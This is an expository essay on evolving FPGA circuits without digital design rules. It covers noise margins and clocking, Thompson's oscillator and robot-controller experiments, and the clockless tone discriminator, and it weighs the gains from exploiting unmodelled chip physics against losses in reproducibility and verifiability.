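# Letting optimizers exploit unmodelled physics: what is gained in capability and lost in verifiability

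## How design abstractions make circuits predictable

A design abstraction is a simplified model of a physical system that engineers use in place of the full physics. The most familiar one in electronics is digital logic, which treats a transistor as a switch that is either on or off, although a real transistor passes a continuous range of currents and takes time to change between them. The model is accurate only while the hardware meets its assumptions, so engineers follow design rules that restrict what they may build. One such rule requires every part of a circuit to update on the tick of a common clock.

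In the 1990s several researchers had computers search for circuits by trial and error, in a process modelled on biological evolution, and tested the candidates on physical chips. In *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995) argued that such a search needs no simplified model and can therefore drop the design rules, which allows circuits that human designers exclude. Critics and the same researchers warned that the resulting circuits may fail on other chips, be hard to explain and be unsafe to rely on.

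### From voltages to bits

MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) start with a hypothetical design that fails. A circuit carries a black-and-white picture as a voltage, with 0 volts for black, 1 volt for white and the values between for greys. Some of its blocks copy their input, and the others turn a voltage V into 1 − V, which gives the picture's negative. In theory, a chain with an even number of inverting blocks returns the original picture exactly. In practice, each block adds a small error to its output because manufacturing, temperature and other conditions vary. The resulting voltage is still a valid shade of grey, so later blocks cannot detect the error. The errors add up along the chain, and a large enough system produces a useless picture.

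Designers make circuits predictable by letting the continuous voltage carry only two values, 0 and 1. They leave a gap between the two voltage ranges, called the forbidden zone, because telling which side of a single dividing line a nearby voltage falls on would take precise, expensive parts. They do not specify what a device does with an input in this zone. They also hold outputs to stricter limits than inputs. Otherwise, a gate could send a barely valid 0, and a little electrical noise on the wire would push it into the forbidden zone before it arrived.

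The distance between the output limit and the input limit is the noise margin. Texas Instruments' *LVC Characterization Information* (1996) gives typical limits for CMOS and TTL, two families of logic chip, and the margins follow by subtraction:

| | 5-volt CMOS | TTL |
|---|---|---|
| Highest output for a 0 | 0.5 V | 0.4 V |
| Highest input that counts as 0 | 1.5 V | 0.8 V |
| Lowest input that counts as 1 | 3.5 V | 2.0 V |
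| Lowest output for a 1 | 4.44 V | 2.4 V |
| Noise margin for a 0 | 1.0 V | 0.4 V |
| Noise margin for a 1 | 0.94 V | 0.4 V |

If a CMOS gate sends a 0 at 0.5 volts and a neighbouring wire adds 0.7 volts of interference, the 1.2 volts that arrives still counts as 0. If the receiving gate passes the value on, it outputs 0.5 volts or less, so the interference is not passed on with it. The same limits show which parts an engineer can't connect directly. A TTL part with a 3.3-volt supply cannot output the 3.5 volts that a 5-volt CMOS input needs for a 1, so Texas Instruments sold a part with two power supplies to connect such parts.

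Cleaning up a signal this way requires an amplifier. A CMOS gate that repeats its input must output no more than 0.5 volts when the input is 1.5 volts, and at least 4.44 volts when the input is 3.5 volts. The output must therefore rise by at least 3.94 volts while the input rises by 2, an average gain of about two. MIT OpenCourseWare shows that positive noise margins always require a gain above one somewhere in the forbidden zone. The gain cannot stay that high across the whole input range because the output must remain between ground and the supply voltage, so the curve flattens at both ends, where the amplifier saturates.

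A logic gate is an analogue amplifier with enough gain that its output is nearly always at one end of its range or the other. At these ends the amplifier's response is flat, so a disturbance at the input hardly changes the output. In the steep middle, the amplifier enlarges small differences, and its exact output depends on the temperature, the supply voltage and the individual transistors. The voltage rule makes a circuit immune to any noise smaller than the margin, but the circuit can then only pass quickly through the steep middle, which is where an audio amplifier operates all the time.

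### Feedback and the clock

Voltage limits make single gates dependable, but engineers also need to predict what thousands of gates do together. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, they can do this if the circuit meets certain conditions. Each part must have a table that gives its output for every combination of inputs (eight rows for three inputs) and an upper bound on its delay. Each input must have exactly one source, and no path through the circuit may loop back on itself. An engineer can then work out every signal by following the wires from input to output, and find the circuit's delay by adding the delays along the slowest path. The method works for circuits of any size, and engineers don't need to know what is inside the parts to use it.

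The ban on loops rules out feedback, in which a gate's output leads back to its own input. Circuits with feedback can oscillate, or settle into different states depending on which of two signals arrived first. But feedback also lets circuits store information, which computers need. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sequential Logic* (2017) explains how engineers allow feedback in controlled forms. Two inverters in a ring hold a bit indefinitely, because each one's output maintains the other's. The ring also has a third, metastable state, in which both voltages balance between 0 and 1 until a tiny disturbance pushes the ring into one of its two stable states. Nobody can predict which state it will settle into or exactly when.

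Designers avoid that condition by confining feedback to memory elements called registers and by driving all the registers from one clock. A register samples its input at the moment the clock signal rises and holds the sampled value until the next rise. For this to work the input must be steady for a short setup time before the clock edge and a short hold time after it. Every path from one register to the next must therefore satisfy two inequalities:

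- clock period ≥ longest register delay + longest logic delay + setup time
- hold time ≤ shortest time for which the old value survives in the register + the same for the logic

In the notes' worked example, a register delay of 3 nanoseconds, a logic delay of 5 and a setup time of 2 add up to a minimum clock period of 10 nanoseconds, which allows at most 100 million ticks a second.

Between clock ticks, signals reach a gate at slightly different moments, and its output may briefly switch to a wrong value before it settles. Engineers call these brief states transients. They need not model them, because no register samples a signal until the transients have died away. The clock thus lets a designer treat time as a series of whole steps, but in exchange, what the circuit computes must not depend on exact delays, pulse lengths or the relative timing of signals.

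Thompson and colleagues concluded that engineers must suppress in the hardware whatever their model leaves out, so the choice of model also limits which circuits anyone can build. Every chip, for example, has parasitic effects, which are unintended electrical properties such as stray capacitance between neighbouring wires. Digital designers treat these effects only as noise that the margins must absorb and delay that the clock period must allow for. A circuit that used stray capacitance would break the rules of digital design even if it worked perfectly.

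### Reconfigurable chips

Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) made it practical to test thousands of circuits on real hardware, because no one has to manufacture each circuit. *Neuroevolving Electronic Dynamical Networks* (2024) describes an FPGA as a reprogrammable integrated circuit with a large array of configurable logic blocks that users can connect into their own circuits.

Xilinx's data sheet *XC6200 Field Programmable Gate Arrays* (1997) describes the chip family used in the field's best-known experiment, which evolved a circuit that tells two audio tones apart. One chip in the family, the XC6216, has 4,096 cells in a 64-by-64 grid. Each cell contains several multiplexers, which pass on one of their inputs and block the rest. A multiplexer can act as any two-input logic gate. To compute "A and B", for instance, it passes on B when A is 1 and passes on A when A is 0. Bits in a memory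 on the chip determine what each cell computes and which neighbours it takes its inputs from. A computer can rewrite these bits an unlimited number of times, and each new pattern makes the chip a physically different circuit.

Xilinx let users run different registers from different clocks but recommended a single global clock, saying that it reduces timing problems and makes simulations more reliable. The chip didn't enforce this recommendation, so a configuration that ignored it would still load. The cells are amplifiers made of transistors, and when a circuit doesn't follow the design rules, they may behave in ways the digital model can't describe.

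### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and breeds new ones from the better candidates. Each candidate is a string of bits. For an FPGA, these can be the configuration bits themselves. A formula called the fitness function scores each candidate, and selection gives high scorers more offspring. Crossover joins part of one parent's string to the remaining part of another's, and mutation flips a few bits at random. The program then scores the new generation and repeats the process. Thompson and colleagues used populations of 30. Their program discarded the 5 lowest scorers, ranked the other 25, and made the best of them twenty times as likely to be chosen for breeding as the worst. It applied crossover with probability 0.7 and copied the single best string unchanged into the next generation.

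Without mutation, the population gets stuck on its best existing string, but too much mutation destroys gains faster than selection can restore them. Thompson and colleagues set the upper limit at m = ln σ / l, a result Eigen and Schuster had derived for populations of reproducing molecules. In this formula, m is the chance of mutation per bit, l is the length of the string, and σ is the factor by which selection favours the best string over the average of the rest. Values of σ between 2 and 20 give a limit of roughly 0.7 to 3 mutations per string, whatever its length. Thompson and colleagues recommended 1 to 5 mutations per string because crossover and unused stretches of the string both raise the tolerable rate.

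The search moves in small steps and keeps a change when the score holds up. It doesn't take gates, clocks or voltage limits into account unless the experimenter builds them in, either by restricting which strings are allowed or by writing them into the fitness function. In unconstrained evolution, the experimenter leaves these design rules out, and the search ranges over physical configurations, scoring each one only on its overall behaviour.

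*On the Practicality of Intrinsic Reconfiguration As a Fault Recovery Method* gives the usual definitions of two ways to score candidates. In extrinsic evolution, software evaluates them, and in intrinsic evolution, the experimenter runs each one on real hardware. An extrinsic search can use only the effects that the programmer wrote into the simulator. An intrinsic search can also use uncharacterized physics, meaning physical effects that influence the result but appear in no model the designer has, and it can come to depend on them without anyone noticing. Better simulators would only partly close this gap, because Thompson and colleagues found that simulating a chip's physical properties in detail often took too much computation to be practical.

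Measurements in intrinsic evaluation are noisy, so the experimenter can never be certain which candidate is best. The larger problem is the time it takes to download a configuration, program the device and test it. According to *On the Practicality of Intrinsic Reconfiguration As a Fault Recovery Method*, most studies largely ignored this time because they used simulators. *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024) nevertheless used intrinsic evaluation to evolve circuits with feedback and no clock on a low-cost hobbyist board, and set out to show that a run could finish within hours or days. A program can directly change the contents of the logic cells in the board's FPGA. Without that feature, each such change had required compiling a new configuration, which itself took hours to days.

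### Four senses of verifiability

Verifying a device can mean reproducing its result on another unit, explaining how it works, predicting its behaviour across its operating envelope, or proving that it meets a specification. The operating envelope is the range of temperatures, voltages, chips and loads over which the device must work. For example, Microchip's *3.3V LVTTL/3.3V LVCMOS* lists input voltage limits for chip temperatures from −55 to 125 °C.

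A device can have some of these properties and lack others. For example, according to MIT OpenCourseWare, a 1.7-gigahertz computer processor and a 2-gigahertz one may be the same design. Intel manufactures many copies, measures their delays and sells the fast ones as the better product.

Engineers can explain the difference by small variations in manufacture, which change the delay of the gates. By the first inequality above, a shorter delay permits a shorter clock period. Engineers can also predict how the speed will change in use, because manufacturers measure how delay varies with operating conditions. Texas Instruments, for example, plotted the delay of its own logic parts against temperature, supply voltage, load and the number of outputs switching at once.

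However, nobody can reproduce the speed at will, since the next chip off the line may run at only 1.7 gigahertz. Nor can anyone prove the speed from the design, because a proof would need the delays of that particular piece of silicon, which can only be measured. By contrast, every defect-free copy of the processor computes the same function, whatever its speed, and an engineer can prove which function it is from the truth tables of its gates. The design rules have confined the variation between chips to their speed, which affects their price but not their results.

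## The argument for evolution without design rules, and its first experiments

The rules that make every good copy of a processor compute the same function also forbid most of what the silicon can do. Thompson and colleagues argued that this price is unnecessary when a search produces the circuit instead of a person. Their argument has three steps:

1. Designers must suppress whatever their model leaves out, and so they exclude most of the circuits that the hardware could form.
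2. A search that builds each candidate in real hardware, and scores only its behaviour, needs no model of the hardware and can use the excluded circuits.
3. Some of those circuits will work better than conventional ones, or need fewer parts.

The argument covers design rules about both structure and timing. Designers divide a large system into modules that interact as little as possible, so that they can work on one at a time. Thompson and colleagues objected that many complex systems have no such division, or no obvious one. Requiring a circuit to move in clocked steps also allows only a subset of what its parts can do. Without a clock, the interval between two signals can take any value, so a circuit can carry a continuous quantity in its timing even if every signal is always 0 or 1.

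In *Evolving Electronic Robot Controllers that Exploit Hardware Resources*, Thompson listed glitches, transients, metastability and cross-talk (interference between neighbouring wires) as things that designers avoid and evolution might use. He added that evolution could even use a defect in the silicon, by finding a role for whatever the faulty part did. The argument is not specific to silicon, and later researchers applied it to other materials, such as liquid crystal.

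There was already some evidence that good circuits exist outside the digital rules. Thompson and colleagues pointed to Carver Mead's "silicon retina", a chip whose transistors work mostly at voltages where a digital designer would count them as off. But people designed that chip, so it also shows that engineers can find some of these circuits without evolutionary search, by changing their model.

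The search needs no model of the hardware under test, but the experimenter still chooses the building blocks, how a string of bits describes a circuit, and the scoring formula. Evolution may also need some structure. Thompson and colleagues cited the biologist Günter Wagner, who argued that separate functions of an organism need separate genetic representation, because otherwise a mutation that improves one function will disrupt the others. They answered that such functions are components of a circuit's behaviour and need not match separate parts of its wiring. They left open what kind of modules, if any, an evolved circuit should have.

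### Whether a search can find the better circuits

Part of the third step is true by definition. Let D be the set of circuits that obey the design rules, U the larger set of all configurations that the hardware accepts, and f any score. Since D lies inside U,

max f over U ≥ max f over D

and the best circuit in the larger set scores at least as well as the best conventional one. It doesn't follow that any circuit in U scores strictly better, or that a search would find it. Dropping the rules adds useless circuits as well as good ones, and a run can test only a tiny sample. In the first experiment that Thompson and colleagues reported, 2,424 bits described each candidate. That allows about 10⁷³⁰ different strings, of which the run scored about 1,200.

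The inequality also applies only to the score f. If the experimenter measures f on one chip at room temperature, the winner is the best circuit for that chip at that temperature, and a conventional circuit with a lower score may still be the better product.

Thompson and colleagues called natural evolution the existence proof for their approach, "given appropriate resources". They also explained why a population might travel far through such a large space. Many mutations are neutral, meaning they leave the score unchanged, but some of these make a later improvement possible. Suppose that two bits raise the score only if both are 1. Changing 00 to 01 leaves the score unchanged, but 11 is then one mutation away. In a space with very many dimensions, chains of neutral changes can connect distant regions, so a population gets stuck less easily than the usual picture of hills and valleys suggests.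 Only experiments can show whether such chains exist for a particular chip and task.

The larger set may also contain circuits that are easier to improve. Conventional circuits are the product of top-down design, and they may not improve gradually when a program flips one bit at a time. If they don't, the design rules would make the search harder even though they shrink the space. Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, quotes a similar warning from Thompson about building design knowledge into the search. Such knowledge saves time if evolution would have had to rediscover it anyway, but if it only reflects how people solve the problem, it can steer the search in directions that suit neither evolution nor the chip. Raman and Wagner (2010) made a related point that organisms survive random mutations and acquire new properties through them, while man-made systems are often less robust.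 These arguments do not show that the unconventional circuits on a given chip are more evolvable.

Unconventional circuits might also be worth finding because engineers could learn from them. Layzell expected that analysing evolved circuits could reveal electronic properties that designers had not yet used and could then build into their own circuits. Somebody would first have to work out at least part of how the circuit functions. Layzell thought this would be hard because evolved circuits are full of feedback paths and engineers cannot divide them into parts with separate functions.

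Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999), in *Explorations in design space*, separated claims that the original argument had combined. Their first hypothesis was that conventional methods never consider most of the possible circuits, and their second was that evolutionary algorithms can explore some of the neglected regions. They judged both true. The third was that evolution can in practice produce circuits that are beyond the reach of conventional methods and in some sense better. They called this hypothesis only "a good working one", though they said that practically useful circuits of this kind were in sight. Their caution was justified, since by about 2010 evolved hardware was still limited to problems of roughly the size that evolutionary computation had handled fifteen years earlier, and it seldom competed with conventional designs.

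### An oscillator made of fast gates

A robot's motors respond over milliseconds or seconds, while a logic gate switches in nanoseconds. Engineers usually get the slower timing from a slow clock or a large capacitor that takes time to charge, but large capacitors do not fit on a chip. Thompson and colleagues wanted to know whether evolution could produce slow behaviour from fast gates alone.

They tried this in a simulation with 100 logic gates. Each gate could compute any one of eight simple functions, such as AND or NOT, and could take its inputs from any other gate. At the start the program gave each gate a random delay between 1 and 5 nanoseconds, and these delays stayed fixed for the whole experiment. The task was to make one particular gate produce a square wave of 1 kilohertz, which means alternating between 0.5 milliseconds at 1 and 0.5 milliseconds at 0. Each full trial covered 10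 milliseconds of simulated time. The fitness was 1 divided by the average error, where

average error = (1 / (k − 1)) × Σ |(tₙ − tₙ₋₁) − 0.5 ms|

and tₙ is the time of the n-th change in the output, k is the number of changes, and the sum runs from n = 2 to k.

The best network in the first, random generation oscillated at about 18 megahertz. After 40 generations the best one ran at about 4 kilohertz, roughly 4,500 times slower. Thompson and colleagues described this output as six orders of magnitude slower than the gates, while Layzell said five. Layzell's figure is closer, since the output's period of 0.25 milliseconds is 50,000 to 250,000 times the gate delay of 1 to 5 nanoseconds. The experimenters stopped the run while fitness was still rising because simulating such networks took too much computer time.

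When the experimenters probed the network, they found that it used beating. Two trains of short pulses with slightly different frequencies drift in and out of step, lining up at a rate equal to the difference between the frequencies. Trains at 18 and 18.004 megahertz, for example, would line up 4,000 times a second. The effect depends on continuous differences in timing, so a clock that forced all gates to switch together would remove it. After removing the unconnected gates, the experimenters found beating throughout the remaining 68, and a program that searched the wiring for separate modules found none.

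The network's frequency was four times too high, and it produced brief spikes instead of a square wave, because beating works only with spikes. The formula explains why such a circuit could still win. A spike lasts almost no time, so every second interval is nearly 0.5 milliseconds too short. At 18 megahertz the gaps between spikes are also far too short, and the average error is about 0.5 milliseconds. At 4 kilohertz the gaps last 0.25 milliseconds, which lowers the average error to about 0.375. A 4,500-fold change in frequency had therefore reduced the error by only a quarter. By the same arithmetic, a train of spikes scores best at 2 kilohertz, and at the intended 1 kilohertz it would score no better than at 18 megahertz. Adding a flip-flop that changes its output once per spike would turn the 2-kilohertz train into exactly the square wave the experimenters wanted, but none evolved.

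The experimenters then gave the finished network new random delays, and it performed no better than a randomly generated network. The delays had stayed the same in all of the roughly 1,200 evaluations, so no candidate had ever lost points for depending on their exact values. Unknown physics cannot explain the failure, since the program itself had set every delay.

The oscillator is evidence that a search can find a clockless solution that few engineers would have considered, but not that a search makes good use of real silicon. Thompson and colleagues called the simulation quite an unrealistic model of a configurable chip, because it left out every analogue effect except time.

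### A robot controller with 32 bits of memory

Their next experiment used real electronics. Mr Chips, a two-wheeled robot 46 centimetres across, had to stay away from the walls of an empty arena measuring 2.9 by 4.2 metres. Its only sensors were two sonars, one pointing left and one right, which fired five times a second. Each sonar held its output wire at 1 until the first echo returned, so the length of the pulse depended on the distance to the nearest object.

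A conventional controller would time each sonar pulse, pass the two measurements as binary numbers to a clocked central circuit, and use two more circuits to turn its output into pulses for the motors. Thompson and colleagues left out the timers and the motor circuits. They connected the sonar wires directly to a memory chip, whose outputs drove the motors.

The memory served as a lookup table. Its four inputs were the two sonar signals and two of its own outputs, fed back. For each of the 16 input combinations, the table held two output bits, for a total of 32 bits. The evolving string contained these 32 bits and the frequency of a clock, from about 2 hertz to several kilohertz. It also determined, separately for each signal, whether the signal had to wait for the clock or passed straight through.

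The score had one term for each direction of the room. Each term fell from 1.0 when the robot was at the centre to 0.1 when it touched a wall, and the robot lost points while it stood still. Every candidate had four 30-second trials from different starting positions, and its fitness was its worst score of the four. During evolution, the real circuit controlled the robot in a simulated room. The wheels spun in the air while a computer calculated where the robot would have gone and generated the matching sonar signals, with realistic noise.

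After 35 generations the robot avoided the walls well in the simulated room, and the behaviour transferred to a real one. Thompson and colleagues found this surprisingly good for such a small circuit. The controller they analysed used 32 bits of memory and 3 flip-flops, not counting the parts that generated the clock. It could not simply pass the sonar pulses on to the motors, because the pulses were too short to drive them.

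The most useful evidence is a comparison in a footnote. Three more runs of the experiment, with every signal tied to the clock, all failed. Another three, with no signal tied to the clock, each produced a controller that recognisably avoided walls, but much less well than the original. Everything else stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of one design rule. The best results came when the clock was optional, so the clock was useful and only requiring it everywhere did harm. But three runs of each kind is a small sample. The search also found no successful fully clocked circuit with 32 bits and no timers, which is less hardware than the conventional design would use, so the failures do not show that clocked circuits cannot do the task.

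Even this circuit was difficult to explain. In the controller that Thompson and colleagues analysed, the clock ran at 9 hertz, and both sonar signals and one of the two feedback signals bypassed it. The controller's outputs therefore depended partly on which echoes were present at a clock tick. They drew a diagram of its four states and every transition between them. They could convince themselves that the diagram was consistent with the robot's behaviour, but said that predicting the behaviour from it would have been very difficult, because each movement of the robot changes the echoes that arrive next.

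Testing was slow as well. Four 30-second trials for each of 30 candidates take an hour, so 35 generations needed at least 35 hours. Hugo de Garis had suggested speeding up such experiments by simulating the environment in fast electronics beside the evolving circuit. Thompson pointed out that a circuit evolved in an accelerated world must slow down again before it can work in the real one. Lowering the clock frequency slows a clocked circuit, but the speed of an unclocked circuit depends on the physics of its transistors, which nobody can slow by a large factor. Dropping the clock therefore also rules out the easiest way to test circuits faster.

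### Tolerance to faults

Thompson and colleagues expected evolved circuits to tolerate certain faults without any special effort. Mutation fills a population with variants of its best string. A string that scores very well but loses that score when one bit changes has poor offspring, so selection can favour a string that scores slightly lower but keeps its score after such changes. If a hardware fault has the same effect as a mutation, the circuit should tolerate that fault too. In early tests on abstract fitness landscapes, some settings of the algorithm produced strings that were on average 10% less sensitive to single mutations than equivalent strings found by exhaustive search.

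In the robot's memory, a mutation and a stuck bit correspond in exactly this way, since both replace a 0 with a 1 or the reverse. The experimenters flipped each of the 32 bits in turn and ran the robot for 16 trials of 90 seconds with each fault, again in the simulated room. The controller was quite robust. However, they did not know how much of this robustness came from evolution and how much from the circuit's structure, and they tested no conventional controller for comparison.

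They then made one of the harmful faults permanent and let the population continue to evolve. At first no member performed as well as the previous best, but after 10 generations both the average and the best fitness had returned to their old values. Fitness recovered because evolution found another circuit that worked with the fault in place, not because the original circuit tolerated it. This kind of recovery is possible only if the robot can keep testing candidates after the damage.

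### Exploitation against tolerance

The collapse of the oscillator led Thompson and colleagues to state the main objection to their own method. They expected evolution on a real chip to use all of the chip's detailed physics in the same way. They wrote that engineers must weigh this exploitation against the circuit's sensitivity to changes in the same physical properties. A circuit must always tolerate some change, because temperature and supply voltage fluctuate, chips age, and a commercial circuit must work on many chips.

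Conventional engineers face the same trade-off, and Layzell gives an example. The BC109, a common transistor, has a typical current gain of 350, but the gain of individual units ranges from 200 to 800. An engineer who knows the gain of one unit can build an amplifier around it with only two external resistors, but the amplifier fails if someone substitutes another BC109. A design that works with any unit above a minimum gain needs about four times as many external components. An evolved circuit may be small partly because it also relies on the properties of its particular components, and it may likewise fail when they are replaced.

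Thompson and colleagues proposed several remedies:

- vary the temperature or the power supply while scoring the candidates;
- score each candidate on several chips of the same type;
- move or rotate the circuit on a single chip, so that it has to work with different cells;
- describe circuits in a way that forces them to repeat the same structure, so that each copy has to cope with its own part of the chip;
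- let evolution continue for a while whenever the circuit moves to a new chip.

The first four vary a property that would otherwise stay constant during the search, so that a circuit that depends on its exact value loses points. The robot's score already worked this way for starting positions, since only the worst of four trials counted. Varying a property protects the circuit only against variations that the experimenter thought to include. Evolving the circuit further on each new chip keeps more of the benefit of that chip's physics, and Layzell reports that a later circuit needed relatively few extra generations to recover after moving to a new chip. But each chip then has its own configuration, and a manufacturer would have to check them one by one.

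Layzell considered the first remedy impractical for temperature. A candidate would have to pass through several temperatures during an evaluation that might last a second, and the packaging of commercial chips cannot withstand such rapid changes. He thought the only practical method was to test every candidate on several chips, each held at a different temperature.

Thompson and colleagues believed that even a circuit evolved for tolerance could make much more detailed use of the hardware than a conventional design, because designers who start from exact descriptions of individual transistors soon have to simplify. Layzell was less sure, and warned that testing on several chips would inevitably restrict which physical effects evolution could use. He wondered whether researchers should accept this while they still had so many of those effects to discover.

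## The tone discriminator evolved on a single chip

The two earlier experiments gave evolution little physics to exploit, because the oscillator existed only in a simulator without analogue voltages and the robot's controller had only 32 bits of memory. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes how Thompson applied the same approach directly to the configuration of a real FPGA in 1996, producing a circuit that tells two audio tones apart without a clock or any parts outside the chip.

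### The task and the chip

The circuit receives a square wave at either 1 kilohertz or 10 kilohertz. Its output should be a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. A circuit like this could decode binary data sent over a telephone line as two frequencies, but Thompson meant the task only as a first step towards signal processing.

The task is trivial with a clock, because a circuit can count the ticks in each cycle of the input, and a 1-kilohertz cycle contains ten times as many as a 10-kilohertz one. An external resistor and capacitor would also provide a time reference. Thompson supplied neither a clock nor these components, only 100 logic cells, each of which passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds. A single cycle of the faster tone lasts 0.1 milliseconds, more than 20,000 times as long. He wrote that many people thought the task impossible.

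A circuit that follows the digital rules could not reliably tell the two tones apart. Without a clock, those rules forbid feedback, so signals can only travel forwards from input to output. The longest possible path, through all 100 cells, takes about half a microsecond. After that, the output depends only on whether the current input is 0 or 1, and both tones spend half their time at each value. The tones can therefore produce different outputs only in the half microsecond after each change of the input, which is about 1% of the time for the fast tone and 0.1% for the slow one. Any successful circuit had to use feedback.

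Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of a pre-release XC6216 and allowed connections only between neighbouring cells. On each of its four sides, a cell can send out the result of its own logic function or pass along a signal that arrived from another side, so it can act as a gate and a wire at the same time. Each cell takes 18 bits to configure, so the whole corner takes 1,800. Every connection inside the chip is one-way, so no configuration can join two outputs and damage the device, and the program could therefore load any string of bits without checking it first.

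The population consisted of 50 random strings. As before, the program copied the best string unchanged into each new generation and used the same crossover probability. It gave the best string twice as many expected offspring as the middle-ranked one and flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string, within the range Thompson and colleagues had recommended.

### How the program scored a circuit

To test a candidate, the program reset the chip, loaded the 1,800 bits and played ten tones of half a second each. Five were at 1 kilohertz and five at 10 kilohertz, in a random order that changed every time. During each tone an analogue integrator added up the output voltage, so its final reading was proportional to the average voltage over that half second. The score was

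fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ Σ iₜ (over the 1 kHz tones) − k₂ Σ iₜ (over the 10 kHz tones) |

where iₜ is the integrator's reading at the end of tone t, k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973.

The two sums measure how high the output was during each kind of tone. If a circuit responds to both tones in the same way, the sums nearly cancel. The score is highest when the output stays at 5 volts throughout one tone and at 0 volts throughout the other. The vertical bars take the absolute value of the difference, so either tone can produce the high output. Thompson thought it generally wise to accept as many kinds of solution as possible, since that makes one easier to find.

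The constants k₁ and k₂ correct a fault in the measurement. A circuit that connects its input directly to its output averages 2.5 volts for both tones and should score zero. But the integrator's readings depended slightly on frequency, and the values of the constants imply a difference of about 0.7% between the tones. When Thompson set both constants to 1, this difference gave these useless circuits a small score, and evolution could not get past them because it was exploiting the measurement error instead of solving the task. He then adjusted the constants so that these circuits scored zero.

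Thompson at first scored circuits only by whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical 1 from a 0, and those experiments failed. He later used the average voltage, which gives a slightly better score to a circuit whose output drops by a tenth of a volt during one tone, even if the output never crosses the threshold. The digital abstraction therefore hindered even the scoring, although the finished circuit had to produce a digital output.

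The formula has no term for the number of cells, the temperature or performance on other chips. Brief errors also have little effect on it. If the output jumps to the wrong voltage for half a millisecond during a tone, the average for that tone changes by only 0.1%.

Each test used ten half-second tones and so took 5 seconds. A population of 50 over 5,000 generations needs 250,000 tests, which take about 14.5 days. This fits Thompson's statement that the run took two to three weeks. The run tested only a tiny share of the 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible configurations. Thompson worked on another project during the run and wrote that the experiment "consumed no human time". That is true of the run itself, but he had already spent time building the electronics and finding a score that worked.

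### Five thousand generations

An oscilloscope connected to the output showed how the best circuit changed:

| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Steady 5 V | Steady 5 V |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high, with occasional low pulses | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost steady 5 V | Not yet steady |
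| 1,400 | Mostly high, with irregular waveforms | Mostly low, with irregular waveforms |
| 2,800 | Steady 0 V | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | 0 V, apart from rare spikes | 5 V, apart from rare spikes |
| 5,000 | Steady 0 V | Steady 5 V |

No circuit in the first generation could do any part of the task. Thompson attributed the winner's tiny score to noise, but its steady 5-volt output would earn a small score even without noise. That output produces equal readings for both tones, but k₁ and k₂ differ by 0.7%, so the formula's two terms do not quite cancel, whereas a steady 0 volts would have scored exactly zero.

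The copy of the input at generation 220 was inexact. Where the wave should have been high, the output oscillated faster than the chip's logic can switch, so the voltage hovered slightly below its normal level. This was the first visible sign that the circuit was not behaving digitally. By generation 1,400, an untidy response to both tones had replaced the nearly perfect response to the 1-kilohertz tone. Under the formula, a circuit that holds 5 volts for one tone and copies the other scores only about half the maximum, so a circuit that responds mostly correctly to both can score higher.

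Thompson wrote that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The cells were connected in loops without a clock, so they did not have to settle at 0 or 1 before their inputs changed again. He concluded that voltages in the network varied continuously in both size and timing, and that the network was not really a logic circuit.

Between generations 2,550 and 2,800 the output also reversed, from high for the slow tone to high for the fast one. A circuit halfway between these two behaviours would have scored close to zero, so the change probably happened in a single step, such as a mutation that inverted the output. The last occasional spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and nothing visible changed in the remaining 900 generations. When Thompson switched the tone, the final circuit's output changed cleanly, with no delay he could see.

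The members of the population were already genetically similar before their scores began to rise. In a standard genetic algorithm, such similarity means the search is over. Thompson and colleagues had expected a population of near-relatives to keep evolving through mutations that don't affect the score, and this run is consistent with that. However, a single successful run can't show how often the method succeeds.

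### Which cells the circuit used

Thompson next tried to find out which of the 100 cells the final circuit needed. He began with the wiring diagram and removed every cell and wire that had no route to the output, which left about half of them. He kept some connections that in theory had no effect, because nobody knew how the cells would behave in feedback loops without a clock.

A program then tested the cells on the chip. It chose a cell at random, fixed the output of its logic function at 0 or 1, which Thompson called clamping, and measured the score again. If the score fell, the program restored the cell. Otherwise it left the cell clamped and chose another. Thompson used longer measurements for these tests than during evolution, but the program still failed to detect the small influence of some cells in the top-left corner. Clamping all of these cells clearly made the circuit worse, although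 clamping just one seemed harmless. Thompson checked them himself by watching the oscilloscope for rare spikes, several minutes at a time.

By his count, the circuit used 32 cells. The program clamped cells one at a time in random order, so it could have reached a point where it could clamp no more, even if a different, larger set of cells could have been clamped. A smaller working circuit may therefore have been possible.

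Several of the cells that Thompson couldn't clamp without harm, shaded grey in his diagram, had no route to the output. Clamping a grey cell in the top-left corner had only a small effect, either adding stray pulses to the output or slightly delaying its response to a new tone. Two active signals passed through another grey cell, at the bottom right, on their way elsewhere, but none of its neighbours used the result of its own logic function. When Thompson fixed that result at a constant value, the circuit's performance still fell severely.

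Thompson suggested that the grey cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, and later analysis linked the cells to the timing of signals on adjacent paths. In the digital model, they have no influence. An engineer who used the wiring diagram to simplify the circuit would therefore remove these cells and damage the circuit.

Retellings differ on these cells. Davidson (1997), in *Creatures from primordial silicon*, counted 32 essential cells and five more without a connection to the output. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) added these to get 37, and claimed that disabling any one of the five stopped the circuit from telling the tones apart. This last claim contradicts Thompson's own description, in which the grey cells in the top-left corner had only a small effect.

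The circuit is small even though candidates gained no points for using fewer cells. Thompson suggested, but did not test, that selection for strings robust to mutation made it small, because more mutations are harmless when fewer cells take part in the behaviour. He and his colleagues had expected the same selection to produce tolerance to faults.

### Temperature

Thompson measured how the finished circuit responded to frequencies that were not used during its evolution. With the chip's case at 31.2 °C, the output stayed at 5 volts for every frequency above 4.5 kilohertz and at 0 volts for every frequency below 1.6 kilohertz. Between these limits it switched rapidly back and forth, spending more time at 0 volts as the frequency fell. The test tones were 10.4 and 1.04 kilohertz, so at this temperature both were comfortably outside the switching range.

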